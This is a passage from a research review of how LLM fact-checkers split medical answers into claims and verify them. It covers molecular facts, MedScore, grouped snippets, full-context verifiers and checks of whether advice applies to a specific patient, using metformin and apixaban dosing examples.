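The 78% in the first row is probably too favourable, because the researchers adjusted their prompts on those 50 questions. On the other three sets, the system passed about half of the claims that the evaluators considered wrong. It rarely rejected a correct claim, so a failing verdict is stronger evidence than a passing one.

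According to the abstract, the system detected up to 80% of hallucinations, or claims the model had made up. That figure comes from a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the development questions. With GPT-4o, the system detected 50% on those questions and 25% for the tumour board. Only about 1% of the claims in either set were hallucinations, so both percentages are based on a handful of cases.

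Of the four sets, the tumour board patients come closest to the problem of patient correctness, because real patients have other illnesses and earlier treatments, and no guideline passage covers the exact combination. The system improved 20 of the 40 answers and made 3 worse, by far the largest gain. This result has weaker support than the smaller gain in the second set, because a single medically trained scientist, supervised by a senior colleague, judged the tumour board answers, while four physicians who did not know which version they were reading judged the second set.

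The evaluators sorted errors into hallucinations, incorrect information, missing information and lack of context, but the main results give rates only for hallucinations and inaccuracies. They therefore don't show how many of the missed claims were right in general but wrong for that patient, or whether the verifier caught such claims less often than others. This verifier had a better chance of catching them than one that receives only the claim, because it could also use the patient's question.

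Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, in which an LLM criticizes its own complete answer and then rewrites it. They used 20 patient cases with 1,337 criteria for good answers. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with claim-by-claim checks and to 28.3 with the simpler method. For MedGemma 27B, claim-by-claim checks did better, at 24.2 compared with 22.8. With the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods were nearly equal, at 17.6 and 17.5. Splitting an answer into claims therefore does not consistently produce a better corrected answer, though only this method links each claim to a passage that a doctor can read.

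### What a "supported" verdict does to its reader

Those links seem to make doctors trust AI recommendations more. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians read AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Clinicians who saw the recommendations as separate claims with links to guidelines trusted them substantially more than clinicians who saw traditional explanations. This added trust is useful when the recommendations suit the patient, because doctors will not use good advice they distrust.

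However, doctors' average trust can rise whether they become better or worse at spotting recommendations that are right in general but wrong for the patient. Such a recommendation comes with a genuine guideline passage, so it can gain as much trust as one that suits the patient. Vladika and colleagues give no separate result for these recommendations in their account of the trial.

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each case, a website presented results from a simulated clinical trial alongside a machine-learning model's predictions. Physicians considered the model more reliable after reading information about its quality, yet most could not describe how its developers had validated it. Hussain concludes that clinicians may rely too much on such a model even when they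 have tools meant to help them question it.

That model predicted survival and side effects rather than checking claims, so the result applies here only by analogy. In both cases, a reader can trust a sign of quality without knowing what it covers. A doctor who reads "supported" beside a metformin dose may still think of the patient's kidneys, as doctors are trained to do. A patient who reads the same verdict may not know that kidney function matters, and has less reason to look further once the answer has passed a check.

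Researchers could measure this directly by showing readers answers in which every claim has support but the advice is wrong for the patient, as in the metformin example. They could then count how many readers accept the advice with the verdicts and without them. If more readers accept it with the verdicts, the check has made those answers more dangerous.

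## Keeping the condition in what is checked

A verifier can take a condition into account only if it receives the condition. Researchers have tried to supply it by rewriting each claim to include the missing words, by checking related clauses together, and by giving the verifier the whole conversation along with the claim.

### Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense alone

The hard part of decontextualisation is deciding how much context to add. "It is 500 mg twice a day" needs at least the name of the drug and the fact that this is a starting dose. It may also need the kidney function the dose is meant for. If a program adds too little context, the claim can match a source about something else, and if it adds too much, the claim may not match any source even though it is right.

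Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, turned this trade-off into two criteria. Decontextuality means that the rewritten claim, read alone, must have the meaning that the original had in the conversation, including the user's question. Minimality means that the program should choose, among all the rewritten versions that meet this standard, the one that the most documents support:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

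Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of versions that keep the meaning, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support version $m$. A claim that meets both criteria is a "molecular fact", slightly larger than an atomic fact.

Their example is a biography stating that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Given only the name, a verifier could match the claim to a page about another Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" rules that out. Her date of birth and club would also identify her, but a source would have to include those details to support the claim, and few do.

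To produce molecular facts, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the main subject of the claim and, based on its training, whether several people or things share that name. If so, it chooses the kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession or a year of birth. In a second step, it takes that detail from the answer and adds it to the claim. Gunjal and Durrett compared this method with a simple prompt that asks for a self-contained claim and with a stricter prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checker.

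The researchers tested whether rewriting added too much context to 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. When a rewritten claim had gained a second fact, an LLM wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but not that fact. If the verifier accepted the original claim but rejected the rewritten one, the added fact could have caused the failure. After checking these cases by hand, the researchers found needless additions in 9.6% of all claims with the simple prompt and 1.7% with the stricter one. Many other additions were necessary, such as adding "in the US" to "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which is wrong without it.

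The test for too little context used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person.

| Form of the claim | Average length in words | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Stricter prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
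| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

The last column is the most relevant to medicine, because it covers unsupported claims, which the verifier should have rejected. More than three quarters of them passed in atomic form, and about 61% passed as molecular facts, the lowest rate of any method. The researchers also read 25 claims from each method and judged 52% of the molecular facts to be neither ambiguous nor overloaded, compared with 24% for the stricter prompt and 16% for the simple one.

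These results come from biographies in English, and the method assumes that each claim contains one ambiguous name. Added details in a biography show which person the claim is about, but they don't change whether she won the medal. In medicine, an added detail can change whether the claim is true. Many documents support "500 mg twice a day is a suitable starting dose of metformin", but none should support the same sentence with "for a person with an eGFR of 27" added. A program that chose the version with the most support would leave out the eGFR.

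The formal definition does not allow this, because a version's supporting documents count only if the version keeps the original meaning. But the program must first identify the eGFR as part of that meaning, and a prompt about ambiguous names contains no instruction to do so.

Minimality is still a useful guide to wording. Probably no guideline has a passage on 68-year-olds with an eGFR of 27, but the US metformin label has a rule for everyone with an eGFR below 30, so a claim about "people with an eGFR below 30" would be easier to look up than one with the patient's exact figures. But to word the claim that way, the LLM must already have the cutoff, which is part of what the search was supposed to find.

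### MedScore's prompt

Huang and colleagues wrote MedScore's prompt for medical answers. It instructs the LLM to keep facts "situated within conditions in the sentence". The LLM must also replace phrases such as "your partner" and vague words such as "this" with a general description taken from the surrounding answer. If a sentence contains nothing to check, the LLM writes "No verifiable claim".

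Ten worked examples follow the instructions in MedScore's prompt, five with claims and five without. One uses the message about rare or uncommon tests, which FActScore's method had split into "The tests are rare" and an unconditional referral. The model answer is "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful." The researchers had GPT-4o draft eight of the examples with FActScore's prompt, corrected the wrong claims by hand, and added more examples until every type of fault in their taxonomy had at least one.

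The instruction covers conditions in the sentence the LLM is splitting, but the examples are less consistent about conditions in other sentences. In one, a doctor worries about someone taking anabolic steroids, particularly together with medicines for Addison's disease, a hormone disorder. The next sentence says that these substances carry significant risks. The model answer turns this into "Anabolic steroids may also carry significant risks", which is true but leaves out the illness and the other medicines. An LLM that follows this example will replace "these substances" with the name of the drug but omit the patient's illness.

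Huang and colleagues tested six versions of the prompt on their 300 AskDocs answers. The scores are the average share of claims that passed, first with GPT-4o using no retrieved passages and then with five passages per claim.

| Version of the prompt | Claims per answer | GPT-4o score | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples, no instructions | 18.2 | 44.1% | 47.7% |
| Instructions, no examples | 13.7 | 82.4% | 73.7% |
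| Instructions and 4 examples | 13.1 | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Instructions and 8 examples | 13.2 | 71.9% | 64.3% |
| Instructions and 8 balanced examples | 12.3 | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Instructions and 10 balanced examples | 11.9 | 76.5% | 66.9% |

"Balanced" means that half of the examples contain claims and half contain none. Using examples without instructions produced claims about as poor as those of FActScore's method, so the instructions matter most.

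The researchers read the output of all six versions and chose the last one as the best, although another had scored higher. With instructions alone, the LLM often wrote plausible inferences that went beyond the sentence. Such claims pass easily, but testing them does not check what the chatbot wrote. Reading the output was sensible, but the researchers did not report how many claims kept their conditions under each version. Their choice therefore depends on their own reading, and the experiment does not show which part of the prompt preserves the conditions.

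### Separating the claim from its added context

A rewritten claim contains more than one fact, and the verifier may reject it because of the added part. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The atomic claim "He began his wrestling career" is true, but an LLM rewrote it and gave him a second name that belongs to a different wrestler, so the verifier rejected the rewritten claim.

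DnDScore avoids this by giving the verifier both versions. The prompt marks the short claim as the statement to check and the rewritten one as context. In the wrestler's case, the verifier then accepted the claim. One LLM call produces both versions, so rewriting the claims does not double the number of calls needed for splitting.

Wanner and colleagues tested the method on biographies by 12 LLMs. The average score was 35.9% for the short claims, 47.7% for the rewritten claims and 51.6% for the pairs. The higher score for pairs alone does not prove that their verdicts are more accurate, but many of the changes are plausible because nobody can check a sentence such as "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing who "she" is.

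Adding context to the short claims changed 17% of the verdicts, 16.5% from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. A medical claim that has lost its condition usually passes when it should fail. Context would correct that error by changing the verdict from true to false, which rarely happened in these biographies. One exception was the claim that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, which passed alone but failed once the context named the programme.

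When Huang and colleagues applied DnDScore to their AskDocs answers, they found that most of the claims were invalid. Their examples come from a message about a swollen wrist. The LLM extracted "Your doctor emphasized something" and rewrote it as "The doctor who is responsible for your treatment emphasized something". The rewrite makes clearer which doctor is meant, but a textbook still couldn't confirm any of it. In another case, the LLM added that the patient had kept the wrist raised "as instructed by your doctor", although the message says only that the patient had kept it raised.

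The researchers explain that DnDScore's short claims are about as poor as FActScore's and that its rewriting step corrects only vague references. The rewriting doesn't turn a command into a statement, remove remarks about the conversation or restore a lost condition. The researchers give no count of these faults, and they report only on the quality of the claims. A verifier might still benefit from receiving a claim and its context separately if a better method, such as MedScore's, produced the claims.

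### Checking related clauses together

Another option is to keep the condition and the advice together, which Iqbal and colleagues use snippets to do. For each atomic claim, their annotators asked whether someone reading only that claim could check if it was medically correct. If not, they merged it with the claims that supplied the missing information. They sorted the results into six patterns.

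| Pattern | Decision | Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| A: a list of features or factors of one subject | Merge | 1,008 |
| B: a causal or conditional chain | Merge | 225 |
| C: a conclusion with the reasons for it | Merge | 321 |
| D: a fact that makes sense alone | Keep separate | 617 |
| E: a change of topic | Keep separate | 39 |
| F: different facts about the same subject | Keep separate | 314 |

A conditional chain appears in an answer about a 23-year-old man with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. The answer yields these three atomic claims, reworded slightly here:

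- Doctors generally reserve clozapine for patients who have not responded to at least two adequate trials of antipsychotics.
- Patients must have tried at least one conventional (older) antipsychotic without success.
- Patients must have tried at least one second-generation (newer) antipsychotic without success.

Only the first of the three claims mentions clozapine. Read alone, the other two seem to apply to every patient, or to a treatment the reader has to guess. The annotators merged all three, so the verifier receives one rule together with its conditions. The same approach would keep the two-of-three rule for apixaban as a single claim.

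The guidelines required annotators to keep claims separate when unsure, because merging them later is easier than splitting a bad merge. Annotators agreed fairly well on the boundaries between snippets, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Iqbal and colleagues also automated the process in two ways. In both, a program first splits the answer into numbered sentences by fixed rules. In "atomize-then-group", an LLM then extracts atomic claims and a short summary of the context, and a second call groups the claims into snippets. In "snippet-direct", a single call forms snippets directly from the sentences. Every snippet lists the sentences or claims it came from, so the program can check that nothing is missing.

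For exam-style cases, the LLM also writes the patient's details into the snippet, as the annotators did, so the method combines grouping with rewriting.

Both automatic methods merged more than the annotators did. Atomize-then-group produced 1,578 snippets and snippet-direct 2,132, compared with 2,524 made by hand. The F1 between automatic and human snippets, based on the sentences they contained, was above 0.85 for answers to short consumer questions but only about 0.65 for answers to exam cases. Grouping could matter most in the exam-case answers, because they have the longest chains of reasoning about a patient, but it is also hardest to automate there.

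### How much grouping helps

The researchers then gave six LLMs either an atomic claim or a snippet, with no other information, and asked whether it was true. The table shows each LLM's false-class F1, which measures how well it identified false items.

| Verifier | Atomic claims | Human-made snippets | Atomize-then-group | Snippet-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
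| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 | 0.212 |

Every verifier scored higher on human-made snippets than on atomic claims, and the gain was statistically significant for the first four in the table. With automatic snippets, only GPT-5.4 gained significantly. Four of the other five scored lower on atomize-then-group snippets than on atomic claims, significantly so for Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital that used a small, cheap verifier could therefore get worse results by switching from atomic claims to automatic snippets.

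The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of LLM that made the snippets. Iqbal and colleagues paired each of the six models as snippet-maker with each of the six as verifier. GPT-5.4 scored higher when verifying snippets than when verifying atomic claims, whichever model made the snippets, even Llama 3.1 8B. No other verifier scored significantly higher on any model's snippets than on atomic claims. Their explanation is that a snippet preserves the links between clauses, but only a capable verifier can reason about those links.

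If grouping works by preserving conditions, causal and conditional chains should benefit most. For GPT-5.4, the score on these chains rose by 0.083, from 0.304 to 0.387, the largest gain among the three patterns that call for merging. But standalone facts, which the annotators had only reworded and not merged, gained 0.081.

To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote each atomic claim to stand alone without merging it with any other, and had GPT-5.4 check it again.

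| Type of snippet | Original atomic claim | Rewritten claim | Snippet | Share of the gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or conditional chains (B) | 0.245 | 0.279 | 0.383 | 25% |
| All merged patterns (A–C) | 0.273 | 0.306 | 0.399 | 26% |
| All patterns kept separate (D–F) | 0.365 | 0.449 | 0.454 | 94% |

For merged clauses, rewriting alone recovered only about a quarter of the gain, which is the best evidence that grouping adds something rewriting does not. This makes sense for a chain of clauses, because even a well-worded claim such as "Patients must have tried at least one conventional antipsychotic before clozapine" still lacks the other half of the rule.

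The methods sometimes overlap. In 382 of 4,868 cases, the rewriting LLM rebuilt the merged statement from the shared context, and the researchers excluded these cases. Checking identical text twice changed the score by 0.013, so smaller differences mean little. The gain for chains is 0.138 in this experiment and 0.083 in the other, which suggests its exact size is uncertain.

False items are also more common among snippets, which is another reason for caution. Physicians had marked as false 6.5% of the atomic claims in answers to consumer questions and 10.0% of those in answers to exam cases. Annotators marked 13.6% of the snippets as false in general, partly because one false clause makes a whole snippet false. False-class F1 rises when false items become more common, even if the verifier is no better at finding them.

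For illustration, suppose that a verifier catches 60% of false items and wrongly rejects 15% of true ones. If 10% of the items are false, its precision is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.10}{0.60 \times 0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.90} \approx 0.31$$

and its F1 about 0.41. If 13.6% are false, the same verifier scores about 0.47. Some of GPT-5.4's rise from 0.321 to 0.431 could therefore come from arithmetic, and Iqbal and colleagues do not separate this effect from better checking. The share of the gain that they attribute to grouping may include it too, because rewriting a claim leaves the number of false items unchanged and merging claims does not.

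Grouping can also help only when an answer contains several claims. The answers in the benchmark have a median length of 244 words. In MedHallu, the set of research answers mentioned earlier, the median is 29 words, and GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.694 to 0.720 with atomize-then-group. In HealthFC, a set of consumer health claims that are nearly all single sentences, the score stayed at 0.672.

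### Cost, and declining to answer

Snippets save money on verification because there are fewer items to check, but making them also costs money. Human-made snippets reduce the number of items by 56%, those made by atomize-then-group by 73%, and those made by snippet-direct by 63%.

When GPT-5.4 both makes the snippets by atomize-then-group and checks them, verification costs 54.3% less than for atomic claims. But making the snippets costs $23.63 for the 276 answers, so the whole process is 19.1% more expensive. If the small model GPT-OSS 20B makes the snippets, that step costs $0.20 and the whole process is 34.1% cheaper, but GPT-5.4's gain over atomic claims falls from 0.114 to 0.066. For short answers, atomize-then-group increases the number of LLM calls by 14.5% on MedHallu and 27.1% on HealthFC, because grouping adds a call and removes too few checks to offset it.

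Iqbal and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 access to evidence. It could search the web and PubMed up to five times per snippet, and it reported its confidence in each verdict. When it judged nearly every snippet in the test set, it scored 0.497, hardly more than the 0.491 for a single call without searching. Counting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90 raised the score to 0.552, but those verdicts covered only 61% of the snippets.

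This could be a good trade if a doctor reviews the other 39%, but a patient reading the report would have no verdict on more than a third of the answer. The researchers tried to fill the gap by using the single-call verifier for uncertain snippets and, separately, by limiting retrieval to one type of question. Both methods worked on the answers used for development but did not produce a consistent gain on the test set.

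### Giving the verifier the question and the whole answer

Grouping restores only the clauses that the program puts together. A more direct solution, used in the full-context version of the experiment, is to give the verifier the user's question and the complete answer along with the claim or snippet. The prompt told the verifier to use the answer only to interpret the claim, not as evidence.

The table shows the scores with and without context. The benchmark has training, development and test sets, but the researchers did not train these verifiers on any of them, so the scores on all three are informative.

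| Verifier and unit | Training set (180 answers) | Development set (51) | Test set (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, atomic claims | 0.302 → 0.475 | 0.356 → 0.485 | 0.351 → 0.491 |
| GPT-5.4, snippets | 0.433 → 0.475 | 0.407 → 0.518 | 0.451 → 0.491 |
| GPT-4o, atomic claims | 0.328 → 0.338 | 0.361 → 0.321 | 0.382 → 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, snippets | 0.416 → 0.301 | 0.395 → 0.227 | 0.354 → 0.135 |

When GPT-5.4 was given the whole conversation, it scored 0.491 on the test set whether it checked atomic claims or snippets. The two scores were also equal on the training set, which is four times as large, so the match is probably not a coincidence. Context raised the score on atomic claims far more than grouping had, and with context available, grouping added little or nothing.

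This suggests that grouping helps a strong verifier mainly by supplying context. The verifier can work out the link between two clauses itself if it can read both. A snippet is then a cheaper way to provide some of the same information. Checking human-made snippets with full context cost $3.04 on the test set, compared with $4.46 for atomic claims, not counting the work of making the snippets.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did worse with more context. Its score on atomic claims fell from 0.382 to 0.222 on the test set. That fall calls for some caution, because the score fell much less on the development set and rose slightly on the training set. On snippets, though, its score fell by more than 0.1 on all three sets.

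Iqbal and colleagues describe GPT-4o's full-context verdicts as nearly degenerate, meaning that it gave the same verdict almost every time. That verdict was probably "true", because GPT-4o scored 0.135, while rejecting every snippet in the test set would have scored at least 0.18. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o accepted the claims because the answer was fluent, even though it was instructed not to use the answer as evidence. A developer who adds context to a checker should therefore test that it still rejects false claims.

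DnDScore can be seen as a small version of the same remedy, since it also gives the verifier a claim to judge and separate text for interpreting it. That text is one rewritten sentence rather than a whole answer. This leaves less text that could sway the verifier, but the sentence is also less likely to include a condition stated three sentences earlier.

### Which kind of correctness the scores measure

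The benchmark labels each snippet both for general correctness and for correctness for the patient, but Iqbal and colleagues do not state which label they used for these scores. They appear to have used general correctness, because the full-context prompt asks whether the claim is medically correct "in the real world" and the prompt for the verifier with search tells it to judge the snippet as a general statement. Physicians gave each atomic claim in the comparison only one verdict, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of correctness.

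If the scores use the general label, a verifier that rejected the usual starting dose of metformin because the patient's eGFR was 27 would be penalized for a false alarm. The rise from 0.321 to 0.431, and the score of 0.491 with full context, would then be evidence only that the verifier got better at detecting treatment that is wrong in general, not treatment that is usually right but wrong for the particular patient.

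Using the patient label would not have solved the problem. By the earlier estimate, snippets that are right in general but wrong for the patient make up 8% of all snippets that are wrong for the patient, so a verifier could miss every one of them and still catch the other 92%. Researchers would have to report a separate score for these cases, preferably on a larger set, to find out whether grouping or context helps with them.

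Each of the three remedies could give the verifier the metformin answer's words about normal kidneys. The claim about the dose would still pass, as it would after a perfect split. But rewriting or grouping would also put the condition in the report, where the person with an eGFR of 27 might notice it.

### False details hidden in a larger unit

When a verifier checks larger units, it may miss an error surrounded by correct statements. Suppose a snippet says that adults start metformin at 500 mg twice a day with meals, that doctors increase the dose gradually, and that the maximum is 3,500 mg a day. Everything except the last number agrees with the US label, which sets the maximum at 2,550 mg. A verifier might pass the snippet because most of it is familiar and correct. If it checked the maximum dose alone, as an atomic claim, a search would be more likely to find the correct figure.

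MedSNIP keeps such claims separate. Pattern F covers independent facts about the same subject, and the guidelines explicitly include a single false claim surrounded by true ones. The verifier that searches for evidence also has a rule that a snippet is true only if every important part of it is true.

The weakness of this answer is that the annotators could see the physicians' true-or-false labels while drawing the boundaries, so they could isolate a claim they already knew was false. An automatic method has no such labels when it groups the clauses of a new answer, because the check is meant to find the false ones. It can apply the rest of pattern F by separating facts that don't depend on one another, but it would leave a false clause inside a genuine chain.

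The main scores for automatic snippets also exclude the cases that would best test this risk. Iqbal and colleagues left out snippets that combined claims physicians had marked true with claims they had marked false, which removed 196 of the 1,578 atomize-then-group snippets (12%) and 379 of the 2,132 snippet-direct snippets (18%).

The researchers repeated the scoring with the mixed snippets included, once counting each as false and once using the majority label. In 11 of the 12 combinations of verifier and method, this did not change whether snippets did better or worse than atomic claims, so leaving the mixed snippets out does not explain the overall pattern. The researchers do not report how often a verifier caught the false clause in a mixed snippet, which is the figure that matters to a patient given the wrong maximum dose.

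## Checking whether a claim applies to the patient

A verifier that receives the patient's question can still pass the usual starting dose of metformin, because the dose is right as a general statement. To catch the error, it also needs to check whether a generally true claim holds for the person who asked. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), which describes an AI system for personal health advice, gives the example of vigorous exercise, which benefits most people but can endanger someone with certain heart conditions.

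A program could test whether a claim applies in three steps:

1. Extract the facts about the patient from the question or the medical record.
2. Find the claim's conditions in an authoritative source. For a US medicine, most of them are in the label's sections on dosage, contraindications, interactions and specific populations, such as pregnant women.
3. Compare the facts with the conditions and return "applies", "does not apply" or "unknown".

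The verdicts can be defined exactly. Let $F$ be the known facts and $P(F)$ the set of all possible patients who fit them. As before, $T(c, p, g)$ is 1 if claim $c$ is right for patient $p$ under the label or guideline $g$, and 0 if it is wrong. The verdict is then

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{applies} & \text{if } T(c,p,g)=1 \text{ for every } p \in P(F)\\
\text{does not apply} & \text{if } T(c,p,g)=0 \text{ for every } p \in P(F)\\
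\text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Taken literally, this would make nearly every favourable verdict "unknown". People who ask about apixaban rarely mention that they don't have an artificial heart valve, so $P(F)$ almost always includes somebody who has one. Doctors assume that rare exceptions are absent until something suggests otherwise, as Reiter's default rules allow. The designers of a checker would have to decide, for each drug, which conditions the patient must confirm and which the program may assume. This is a medical decision, and making it carelessly would bring back the original error.

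This procedure is an illustration, not a description of an existing product.

### A patient whose weight is missing

Suppose an 83-year-old man with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation asks a chatbot how much apixaban to take. He says his creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL and he takes no other medicines, but he doesn't mention his weight. The chatbot replies that the dose is 5 mg twice a day. This passes as a general claim because it is the usual dose on the US label.

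Under the label's two-of-three rule, the man has one characteristic for certain (his age) and may have another (a weight of 60 kg or less). He should take 5 mg if he weighs 78 kg but 2.5 mg if he weighs 57 kg, so the verdict on the chatbot's claim is "unknown".

A missing weight does not always matter, however. The next table changes the man's age and creatinine but leaves his weight out every time.

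| Age | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Characteristics he could have | Dose under the US label | Verdict on "5 mg twice a day" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1.1 | 1 or 2 | 5 mg or 2.5 mg | Unknown |
| 83 | 1.7 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 mg | Does not apply |
| 72 | 1.1 | 0 or 1 | 5 mg | Applies |
| 72 | 1.7 | 1 or 2 | 5 mg or 2.5 mg | Unknown |

The weight can change the dose only if the patient has exactly one of the other two characteristics. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, give the general rule for any medical score with a threshold. If $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals that fit the known facts, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the missing facts matter only when

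$$S_{\min} < \tau \leq S_{\max}$$

The same reasoning can show what to ask first. If the man had given neither his weight nor his creatinine, his total could be anything from 1 to 3. The program should ask for his weight first, because he can weigh himself at home, while a creatinine value takes a blood test. If he weighs 60 kg or less, the total is at least 2 and the lower dose is right whatever his creatinine is, so the creatinine affects the choice of dose only if he weighs more.

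### Getting the patient's facts right

A typed question contains few facts, and a program can find them easily. A hospital record is harder to search, because it may contain hundreds of notes, many with text copied from older ones. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs find information in such records. It used the notes of 68 patients at Stanford, with a median of 400 notes each. An LLM wrote questions a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, along with reference answers, and physicians checked both. The final set has 508 questions.

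The best of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, found 78% of the facts in the reference answers on average. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts the models gave were faithful to the record. But omissions are the dangerous failure when checking whether a claim applies to a patient. If a program overlooks an eGFR of 27, it will at best label a claim about a metformin dose "unknown", and it will label it "applies" if its designers let it assume normal kidney function. The 78% may be a little too low, because Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing answers with a single reference underestimates the models. A single laboratory value may also be easier to find than the average answer, since the models had the most trouble combining several documents.

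*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks statements already written about a patient. It splits the text into claims and the patient's notes into facts in the same way, then retrieves the facts most relevant to each claim. An LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, then marks the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, an LLM-written summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim as not supported.

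Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by an LLM, for a total of 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement, and all the clinicians together spent 1,618 hours. VeriFact agreed with the final human verdicts up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The researchers say this suggests that VeriFact checks facts against a record better than the average clinician does.

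The two percentages do not establish that, because they measure different things. Two clinicians can disagree when either of them makes a mistake, but the final verdicts came from a majority vote and further review, which remove many mistakes. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possible verdicts, that each clinician is right with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree 88.5% of the time if

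$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.885, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.94$$

On these assumptions, a typical clinician would agree with a perfect set of verdicts about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact agreed with the final verdicts.

Clinicians also often disagreed about which claims were wrong. Among the atomic claims from LLM-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement was only 34.0%. Selecting claims that someone objected to necessarily lowers this figure, but it still means that all three clinicians gave the same verdict on at most about a third of these claims.

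### Why two correct checks are not enough

A hospital could use VeriFact for statements about the patient and a verifier that consults drug labels for statements about the drug. For the person who asked about metformin, the record would support the eGFR of 27 and the label would support the usual starting dose. Neither check compares the eGFR in the record with the limit in the label, so both statements could pass even though the dose is wrong for this patient.

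A record can even support a mistake. Suppose a doctor has wrongly prescribed 5 mg of apixaban twice a day to the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg, which is twice the dose recommended for her. VeriFact should mark "The patient takes 5 mg twice a day" as supported, because it is true, and a label checker should accept 5 mg as the usual dose. Both verdicts would be correct, but neither would identify the prescribing error.

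### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospital software has long been able to check a drug order against the patient's data. When a doctor orders a drug that the kidneys remove, the prescribing program can read the latest creatinine result, estimate kidney function, compare it with a limit stored for that drug, and show a warning or suggest a lower dose. Other alerts cover allergies and interactions between drugs.

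The comparison is simple because the data are already structured. A prescription names one drug and one dose, the laboratory result is a number in a fixed field, and specialists have turned the conditions on the label into rules. A chatbot's answer and a patient's typed question are ordinary prose, so an LLM would have to convert both into structured data before a program could compare them. The older software is good evidence that matching a drug to a patient is feasible, but not that an LLM can do this conversion reliably.

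Doctors also override many of these alerts, sometimes for good reasons. The patient may have taken the combination safely for years, or the creatinine result may be out of date. But a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Patients could do the same if a checker reported every minor condition, and they are less able than doctors to tell which warnings matter.

### Noticing that a missing fact matters

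Watanabe and colleagues tested whether LLMs can tell when a missing fact could change the result. They chose 16 scoring systems that doctors use. One is the CHADS₂ score, which adds up points for five risk factors, such as diabetes and an earlier stroke, to estimate the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. A physician wrote 94 cases. Some were complete, some lacked facts that could not change the result, and some lacked facts that could. For each case, a model had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly.

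With complete information, the eight models were nearly always right. The next table shows how often they were right when facts were missing, first with a plain prompt and then with a cautious one. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Missing facts cannot change the result: plain → cautious | Missing facts can change the result: plain → cautious |
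|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 86% | 57% → 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 89% | 32% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% → 72% | 62% → 69% |

Each percentage comes from about 30 cases or fewer, and newer models may do better. Still, with the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognized only about one in nine of the cases that nobody could have decided.

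Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature verdicts inevitably produces more needless refusals, but the table supports a milder conclusion. Across all models and prompts, accuracy on undecidable cases and accuracy on decidable ones did tend to move in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.45. Yet the cautious prompt helped every model with the undecidable cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the decidable ones. Llama's accuracy on those fell sharply, from 81% to 62%.

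The researchers also examined 125 wrong answers that the models gave when asked to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing fact. An LLM that did this for the 83-year-old man would probably assume an ordinary weight and recommend 5 mg, which would be wrong if he weighs 57 kg.

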